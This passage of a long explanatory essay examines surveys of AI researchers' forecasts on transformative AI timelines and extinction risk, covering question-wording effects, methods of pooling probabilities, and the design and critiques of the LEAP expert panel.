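The 10% median seems to be a logical error. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. But the error is smaller than it looks from the medians. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents answer 10% or more. Here that share rose only from 47% to 51%, and with groups of this size, a difference of up to about 5 points could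 easily be chance.

The 2022 round also produced medians of 5%, 5% and 10% on the three questions it included, which is some evidence that the effect is not due to chance. If the effect is real, one explanation is that the question about control describes how the disaster would happen, which can make the disaster easier to imagine.

The 100-year limit lowered estimates, as it logically should. The share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, slightly more than chance would normally produce. The small drop suggests that most people who worry about such an outcome expect it within a century, if it happens at all.

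The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes all three questions broader than extinction. It covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that the fraction is low, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. Many headlines have called the result a "risk of extinction", which AI Impacts warns can be misleading.

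A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute also shows how much the definition of a disaster can matter. Experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity, and Ezra Karger, who worked on the tournament, describes the results in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Superforecasters gave 0.38% and 2%. The organisers spent about six months on their definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to three pages, while ESPAI gave its respondents one sentence.

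### Percentages and odds

All of these questions asked for a probability as a percentage. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for probabilities in a different format, the answers changed greatly.

In one survey, 912 college graduates gave their forecasts as percentages. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

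The first answer for extinction from any cause, 5%, was 750,000 times as high as the second. If the AI researchers' 5% is equally sensitive to question wording, it is a very poor measure of how much risk they see.

In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace argues that the 5% is probably sound. Her first reason is that people who believe the chance is 0.0001%, but feel they should enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. But the college graduates made roughly that jump, giving a median of 5% in one survey and 1 in 15 million in the next. Perhaps they had no "real" guess to round, and made up a new one each time from whatever was in the question.

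She also points out that many researchers gave answers well above 5%, and that it would be strange if those who wrote 10% or 50% also meant tiny numbers. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but a weaker one against the possibility that the percentage format raises everyone's answer.

Her third argument is that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities than those who hadn't (a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5%). If familiarity with rare events brought the numbers down, you would expect the opposite. However, people who worry about AI are also more likely to think about it a lot, as Grace and her co-authors acknowledge, so this comparison is weak evidence.

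Grace is more convincing when she says that this is a single, surprising result and that the lower numbers aren't necessarily better. An answer of 1 in 30 million implies that extinction from AI by 2100 is a third as likely as a given baby becoming president, which is an extremely confident claim. The examples may have led people to give tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale leads them to give numbers between 1 and 99.

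The experiment can't separate these effects, because it introduced the odds format and the examples together. Unlike ESPAI, it also didn't split respondents at random between wordings, since the low answers came from a second survey. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed a cleaner test. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and another would see odds with everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll.

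Other research suggests that the odds format alone would have a modest effect in the same direction. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who would answer "5%" to express a slight worry might therefore choose longer odds than 1 in 20. That could plausibly change an answer several-fold, but the format probably wouldn't produce a 750,000-fold difference without the examples.

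The best evidence on Grace's side comes from the tournament, where participants answered in percentages. Both experts and superforecasters put the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. So experts can give very small percentages when they think a risk is very small, and the AI experts still put the risk from AI at 3%. This evidence is limited, though, because asteroid strikes have a historical record and the tournament's participants had months to revise their answers.

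An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team and guessed it would be weaker among experts, most of whom already had views on the topic. Another commenter replied that an effect 100 times weaker would still change an expert's answer by a factor of 10,000. Karger says in the 80,000 Hours interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The institute later included better methods for eliciting such forecasts in its research plans, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Until someone asks AI researchers the odds version of the question, the 5% is best read as a sign that they take the risk seriously, not as a measurement of its size.

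### When different wordings agree

AI Impacts treats the similar answers to its four catastrophe questions as evidence that the 5% result is robust. The answers do show that the result doesn't depend on the vague phrase "extremely bad" or on the lack of a time limit, because versions of the question without these faults got nearly the same answer.

The agreement among the four questions is weaker evidence than four matching results would normally be. Only the three extinction questions went to separate random groups, and each person answered one of them after the five-outcome question. Someone who has just put 5% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" has an obvious reason to write 5% again. All four questions also asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't show how people would answer if asked for odds.

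The median can also stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. A change in wording could shift opinion just as much without changing the median.

When two wordings produce different dates for the same event, at least one date must be wrong by at least half the difference. HLMI can't arrive within eight years of both 2040 and 2057, so at least one of the two formats produced a date that is more than eight years out. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, at least one of those forecasts is wrong by more than 34 years. Agreement between wordings doesn't guarantee accuracy, because researchers who read the same papers and follow the same news can all make the same mistake, however the question is worded.

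## Turning many forecasts into one date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date for HLMI from 1,714 people's answers. Some of the choices they made in the calculation hardly affect the result, while others can move a date by decades.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. In the fixed-years format, they were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

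The team first threw out unusable answers. Some people left blanks. Others gave probabilities that fell as the years went on, which is inconsistent, since anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. These exclusions removed up to 8% of answers across all the questions about dates.

The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a standard family of lopsided curves defined by two numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Each fit produced a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. The team needed these curves because half the sample had given years and the other half probabilities, which can't be averaged directly. Respondents never saw the curves drawn from their answers.

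If *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability for year *t*, *F*₂(*t*) the second person's, and so on up to *n* people, the combined forecast for that year is

(*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*.

For HLMI, this average reaches 50% in 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a "median estimate", which is easy to misread as meaning that half the researchers named an earlier year and half a later one.

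An averaged curve can reach 50% at a date that nobody considers likely. Suppose one researcher is certain that machines will be able to do every job by 2040, and another is certain that this will happen between 2100 and 2120. Their average is 50% from 2040 to 2100, so a slight change in either forecast could move the 50% date by 60 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the probabilities people gave of FAOL by 2080 and 2100 formed two big clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The published FAOL date of 2116 comes soon after those years, so it depends heavily on how many people are in each cluster.

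### Mean, median and odds

Averaging is only one way to combine probabilities. The median is the middle answer once they are in order, or halfway between the middle two if their number is even. A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the *n*th root,

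*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

and then converts the result back to a probability, *O*/(1 + *O*). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

| Rule | 5%, 10% and 90% | 1% and 10% | 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 35% | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Median | 10% | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 27% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

In the first example, the odds are 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. Multiplied together, they give 1/19, because the last two cancel out. The cube root of 1/19 gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of 27%. The median would still be 10% if the third person had said 11% instead of 90%.

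The other two examples are Adamczewski's. When one forecaster cuts an estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the mean barely moves, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about two-thirds. That sensitivity is useful if the forecaster who said 0.1% knows something, but a drawback if they are merely overconfident. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the mean when one expert says 1% and another says 10%, if you know nothing about the subject and can't tell which expert to trust.

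The choice between mean and median matters a great deal in ESPAI. Among respondents who estimated the chance of FAOL within 20 years, the mean was 12.3% and the median 2%. On the broadest of the three extinction questions, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist could accurately report either figure, though the mean is more than three times the median.

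### Where the other averages break down

Averaging the dates people give can be misleading because a few very late answers can greatly raise the mean. Nobody can forecast an arrival before the survey, but people can answer "500 years" or "never", and the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Four "never" answers among the 875 people who got this format would be enough to produce that mean.

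Capping the answers only partly keeps very late dates from pulling up the mean. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000 and gave them a separate box for "never". In their philosophy group, the mean year for a 90% chance of human-level machines was still 2247, compared with a median of 2080.

The median avoids this problem because it gives the same curve whether you take it over years or over probabilities. If at least half of respondents give the event at least a 50% chance by 2060, then at least half have a 50% date of 2060 or earlier. This convenience is the only reason Adamczewski gives for preferring the median.

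The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason. A probability of 0 has odds of 0, and the rule multiplies everyone's odds together, so one person who says 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, even if a thousand others say 60%. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If both appear, the result is undefined. Some software returns 50% in that case, but Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that this is a programmer's convention and doesn't follow from the rule. In ESPAI, many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and for almost any year, many of the fitted curves give probabilities indistinguishable from one or the other.

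One workaround is to cap the extremes, for example by counting every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. Adamczewski rejected this for a headline figure because the choice of cap is subjective and changes the result enormously. But trying different caps showed him how much information the ordinary mean loses. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with caps at about 10% and 90%, so averaging treated an answer of 0.1% much like one of 10%. He considers that too severe, given that the survey asked half the sample for their 10% and 90% dates.

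This sensitivity to small numbers also arises outside ESPAI. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from AI models, describes the same trade-off. Averaging tends to preserve disagreement, while the geometric method favours the region where forecasters agree and reacts strongly to probabilities near zero.

### The same answers, analysed again

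Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving the two questions equal weight, and took the median instead of the mean. He also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones. The results are very different from the published ones:

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves (as published) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

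The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073, and the gap between the 20% and 80% dates shrinks from 79 years to 55. These two changes probably have different causes. When Adamczewski analysed HLMI and FAOL separately with his method, he got 50% dates very similar to the published ones, so most of the 26-year shift must come from adding the FAOL answers.

Switching to medians mainly affects the two ends of the curve. In the early years, a minority who expect HLMI soon pull the mean up, and in the later years a minority of sceptics hold it down. Neither group has much effect on the median, so the median curve starts lower and finishes higher. The sceptics' effect is clearest for FAOL, where the mean curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. If a fifth of respondents think something will practically never happen, the mean can't get past 80%, even if everyone else is certain it will.

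If people understood "every task" and "all occupations" as different achievements, combining the two questions gives a date that forecasts neither. The date also depends on weighting the questions equally, which has no particular justification beyond fairness.

Adamczewski replies that readers will reduce the survey to one number anyway, and that they currently choose the earlier one. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the other 13 gave neither. He also notes, fairly, that the published curves already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which disagree as well. But those two formats at least ask about the same event. A reader who has space for both dates learns more from the separate dates of 2047 and 2116 than from the combined date of 2073.

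He has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, moderate confidence in combining the questions, and "very low" confidence in using the median, even though he rates its effect on the numbers as high. So 2073 is the result of another defensible set of choices, not a correction of 2047. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to open-source code that anyone can use to try different choices.

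### Why bad curve fits hardly matter

On close inspection, the gamma curves look like the weakest part of the published method. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but generally not three, so the fitted curve often doesn't match the person's answers.

In one case that Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting reduced the chance of it taking longer from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000.

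The cause was the rule for choosing the best curve, known as a loss function. The published analysis minimised the squared error, which adds up (*p* − *q*)² over the three points, where *p* is the person's probability and *q* the curve's. By this measure, turning 90% into 99.98% is about as bad as turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which adds up

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)].

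The first error raises the log loss above its minimum by about 26 times as much as the second does. This fits the intuition that "almost certain" and "90%" are very different beliefs. When minimizing squared error couldn't match all three points, it tended to match two closely and miss the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point. Adamczewski estimates that it produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

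Yet changing the loss function hardly changed the combined curve. Adamczewski also tried flexible curves, which pass through all three points and which he developed himself as a commercial product, and several other standard families. These made little difference either. He thinks this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it. Curve fitting is therefore a minor worry for a reader of the headline dates, though it would matter much more to someone using one person's curve or studying the extreme ends of the forecast.

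### A narrow band around wide disagreement

The published graph of the HLMI forecast has a thin shaded band around the averaged curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval, which makes researchers seem much closer to agreement than they are.

The band shows how precisely the survey has measured the average. For example, 837 people got the fixed-years format, and their mean probability of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%. For answers between 0% and 100% with that mean, the margin of error can't be more than

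1.96 × √(0.347 × 0.653 / 837) = 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points either way, no matter how scattered the answers are. The answers themselves were scattered over almost the whole scale. The middle 70% of them ran from 4% to 75%. More respondents would narrow the margin but not the scatter. Grace and colleagues warn about this under their graph, where the band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged.

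Adamczewski replaced the band with a shaded area covering the middle half of the individual curves. In his combined analysis, that area ran from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He chose the middle half because an area containing 95% of the curves would have covered nearly the entire graph.

An averaged curve also hides the difference between uncertainty and disagreement. If every researcher says 50%, the average is 50% and they all agree that the outcome is uncertain. If half say 0% and half say 100%, the average is still 50%, but they are all certain and half of them are wrong. A date published without the range of individual answers could come from either case. Even a wide range isn't always evidence of settled, opposing views, because some of the apparent disagreement in ESPAI comes from differences in question wording.

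For a short summary, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the 50% year. In his version, full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. He adds that rounding these years to 2050 and 2100 loses nothing of value. AI Impacts likewise advises treating the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

### When each rule is justified

Statisticians have studied for decades how to pool probabilities, and the main lesson is that the right rule depends on why the forecasters differ. Tammet and colleagues work out when each common rule gives exactly the correct answer.

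Averaging is correct when each forecast describes a different case and only one case applies. Their example is an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts, and each meaning is equally likely, the correct probability is the average, 55%.

Multiplying the odds is correct when each forecaster has independent evidence about the same case and all started from even odds. If two such forecasters each say 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. The geometric mean of the odds is correct when the forecasters are repeating the same evidence. It is also correct when two forecasters have independent evidence but each exaggerates it by doubling the logarithm of the odds.

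They also simulated a gambler who spreads bets according to the pooled probability. With independent evidence, averaging made the gambler's money grow 21% more slowly than the best achievable rate. With alternative cases, multiplying the odds lost money. The geometric mean of odds did almost as well as averaging with alternative cases and better than averaging with independent evidence. It is therefore a sensible compromise when nobody knows which situation applies, provided no one has answered 0% or 100%.

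AI researchers disagree partly because they hold different theories of how progress works, for example about whether current methods can reach HLMI at all. If only one of these theories is right and nobody can tell which, the situation is close to the Cambridge example, and the published average is a reasonable choice. The median instead describes a typical researcher's forecast, but someone deciding how much to prepare for early HLMI shouldn't disregard a large minority who expect it.

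Many forecasting researchers also extremise the pooled forecast, which usually means pushing it away from 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin whose unknown bias could be anything from always tails to always heads. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. Any average of their forecasts is also 2/3. That is correct if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, there have been two heads and the correct answer is 3/4, as *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows for the same example.

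The usual way to extremise a pooled forecast is to raise its odds to a power greater than 1. Moving from 2/3 to 3/4, for example, raises the odds from 2 to 3, which takes a power of about 1.6. Random error is another reason to extremise, unrelated to evidence. Someone who believes the probability is 97% can err upwards by only three points but downwards by 97, so random errors pull an average towards the middle. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, the median doesn't have this problem.

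Extremising doesn't always help. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one model of forecasters with unequal amounts of information, that a pooled forecast is more likely than not, but not certain, to need extremising. Researchers who publish at the same conferences and read the same papers share much of their evidence, which weakens the case for extremising the ESPAI forecasts.

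A deeper problem is that pushing the average forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. It should be pushed away from the base rate, the probability before anyone has seen any evidence, which is often not 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the evidence points towards rain, so the forecast should go up, but pushing it away from 50% would lower it.

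Nobody knows the base rate for human extinction caused by AI, and an extremised forecast depends heavily on the guess. Extremising a pooled forecast of 5% with a power of 1.5 lowers it to 1.2% if it is pushed away from 50%, but raises it to 55% if it is pushed away from a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

When forecasters have a track record, analysts can avoid such guesses by learning the best weights from past questions. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* for 70 AI forecasters, compared in 16 groups with more than 1,000 shared questions each. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, combined with learned weights, beat the strongest individual. ESPAI's respondents have no comparable record on questions like HLMI, so analysts have to justify their rule for pooling those forecasts by argument.

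## Forecasting panels that question the same people repeatedly

ESPAI questions whoever accepts its invitation in a given year, so a forecast can move between rounds because different people answered. A forecasting panel avoids this by questioning the same people each round. Its organisers can see which members changed their minds and, after a few years, which of them were right.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the first continuing panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys, called waves, for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three waves, in which 339 experts took part. Members explain their forecasts in writing, and most questions have resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a forecast event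 has happened. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions as the experts.

### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they built a separate list for each of four groups:

| Group | Main sources of names | Experts in the first three waves |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors, and lead authors of the top-rated papers at NeurIPS and ICLR | 76 |
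| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models, and technical staff at heavily funded AI companies | 76 |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and a standing panel of prominent US economists | 68 |
| Policy | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI | 119 |

They also let invitees recommend others, asking each to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

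Vetting the members doesn't prevent non-response. The lists eventually held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one survey. The rest of the 339 apparently came by other routes, such as recommendations. That 7% is less than half of ESPAI's response rate, though LEAP asks for a much bigger commitment. Participation ranged from 3.5% on the industry list to 11% on the policy list.

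The team knew whom it had invited, so it could see some of the resulting bias. By a deliberately broad definition, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct both imbalances and any differences in age, experience and a few other traits, and gave each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight. This hardly changed the main results, though weighting can correct only for the traits they measured.

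The 60 superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong forecasting records. The public sample has about 1,400 Americans who opted in through an online platform. It is weighted to match the US population, but its members are unusually diligent, since most had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasts and good written explanations can win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90. ESPAI, which covers a much longer list of topics, took about 16 minutes.

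### From three numbers to a median

One question was what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each panellist gave three numbers: a central forecast, a low figure with a 25% chance that the truth would be below it, and a high figure with a 25% chance that the truth would be above it. The published forecast of 18% is the median of the experts' central forecasts. Murphy and colleagues give three ranges to go with it:

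| What the range describes | Range |
|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' central forecasts | 9% to 30% |
| Median low figure and median high figure | 9% to 28% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% |

The first range measures disagreement between experts, and the second shows how unsure a typical expert was. The pooled distribution combines the two. To make it, the team fitted a curve to each expert's three numbers and took a weighted average of the curves, much as Grace and colleagues did for HLMI. The pooled distribution's variance is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their means. On this question, 47% came from disagreement and 53% from the experts' own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all shared the same central forecast. The far ends of the pooled distribution are less trustworthy, because panellists said nothing about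 outcomes beyond their low and high figures.

The report describes 18% as more than four times the level of late 2024, which it puts at 4.1%. That baseline comes from a paper by Bick and colleagues, but the panellists had seen a figure of 2% from an earlier version of the paper, so they thought they were forecasting a ninefold increase. Some might have given higher forecasts if they had known the starting point was 4.1%.

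Resolution criteria prevent this kind of confusion only if people read them. The team threw out a question about AI in school classrooms because panellists had understood it in opposite ways. In the later wave 9 survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models and the word "initial" limited the question to first releases.

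### What changed in nine months

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question from wave 1. Panellists forecast which level AI would reach by 2040 on a scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. They divided 100% among the levels. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

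The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Average level, wave 1 | Average level, wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Individual forecasts moved more than the averages did, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one. Among experts as a whole, the average probability of level 9 or 10 rose from 32% to 35%. The shift is real but small, and because the scale is roughly logarithmic, it's hard to say what a fifth of a level means. The panel was built around checkable forecasts, but its first trend is on a question that the organisers had told panellists would never be resolved, because it is inherently subjective.

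The institute headed its summary "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", but gave no earlier answers to compare with the new dates. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 80% and, assuming that it happened, gave 2050 as the middle date. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their middle date was 2047.

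The 2050 date gives AGI a 50% chance only within the 80% of cases in which it arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' 75% date, on the same assumption, was 2065, which makes the overall chance by then about 60%. A straight line between the two dates puts the overall 50% point in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, since the medians for different questions may come from different people, but the difference matters when comparing 2050 with ESPAI's 2047.

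### The disputed 23%

In wave 1, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best human minds and do years of research in days, weeks or months. Panellists then estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

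The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a forecast share of votes is not a probability. For example, a prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

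The arithmetic is set out by the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Let *p* be a panellist's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if progress had been slower. The panellist should then expect an average share of

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

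Take someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that "rapid" would get 90% of the votes if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Running the formula backwards shows how many different beliefs could lie behind an answer of 23%:

| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Belief that would produce an answer of 23% |
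|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores such forecasts by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, which is 36% in the example. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Probably few panellists worked this out after reading three pages of scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had taken the question to be about the chance that "rapid" would get the most votes.

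People can also misjudge their colleagues. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 specialists when computers capable of subjective experience would exist, and separately asked them to forecast their peers' answers. The median forecast was a 50% chance by 2050. A participant who agreed but thought the others were more sceptical could have entered 50% for the first question and 30% for the second. An analyst who had only the second answer would get that person's own view wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the group's answer would describe only that group, and Caviola and Saad warn that theirs probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

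The institute accepted the criticism, and by early December 2025 it had changed both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It still defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that a vote gives the organisers something to score. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, said that a stubborn panellist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. He added that the question was one of many and that none of the report's main findings depended on it alone.

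That last point is fair, but the 23% was also one of the figures most likely to be quoted on its own. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the vote, which would give the organisers both an opinion and something to score. The AGI question in wave 8 partly does this, because it asks for a probability, but it is still the probability that a majority of the panel will agree.

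Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that there was no option for anything slower. This could have led panellists to treat substantial progress as the minimum, a problem that rewording the report couldn't fix. Connacher Murphy replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Nobody can tell how much the choice of scenarios mattered without giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question.

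### When the reasons get left out

Written explanations can show that people with similar forecasts mean different things by them. In wave 5, panellists predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

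Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes the post for leaving out the full report's passage on what the milestone would mean. Many panellists wrote that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sports, but struggles with geopolitics. Others noted that the human score has been fixed since 2024, while new AI systems get repeated attempts to beat it. Someone can expect AI to win early on this test and still think the result will show little about forecasting in general.

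Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, since it sells superforecasters' work. The complaint is also a little overstated, because the blog post did say that the significance of the achievement was "debated". But the post did not say what the debate was about, and "bullish" was a poor description of people who were partly predicting that the test would be too easy.

### Trying to persuade each other

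LEAP's members answer separately. The institute's 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, was more intensive. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) first made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers over several months. The organisers rewarded good explanations and persuasion as well as accuracy.

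The experts covered several kinds of catastrophe, so only some of them specialised in AI. Months of argument did little to narrow the disagreement about AI, and the specialists' final probability of human extinction from it was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Hasty reading can't explain this gap, though it can explain some of the disagreement in ESPAI. The drawback of the design is that people who have debated each other no longer give independent forecasts, so any agreement they reach is weaker evidence.

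### Forecasts with a condition attached

Two economists may predict different growth rates because they disagree about AI or about the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) separates the two by asking for forecasts both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. The study surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. In each group, the median forecast for annual US economic growth was 2.5%, above the 2.0% that government and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run.

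If AI comes to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expect economic growth of around 4%. They also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attribute about half of that fall, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. These changes are large but not unprecedented, which suggests that even a forecaster who is sure of rapid AI progress needn't expect explosive economic growth.

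Conditional forecasts also let researchers check whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects average growth of 4% in that case and 2% otherwise, should expect 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.4%, overall. An overall forecast of 5% would contradict those answers. The check is exact for averages but only approximate for medians.

LEAP has made heavy use of conditional questions since wave 9. The forecasts below come from that wave and from wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes:

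| Median expert forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2% | 10% |
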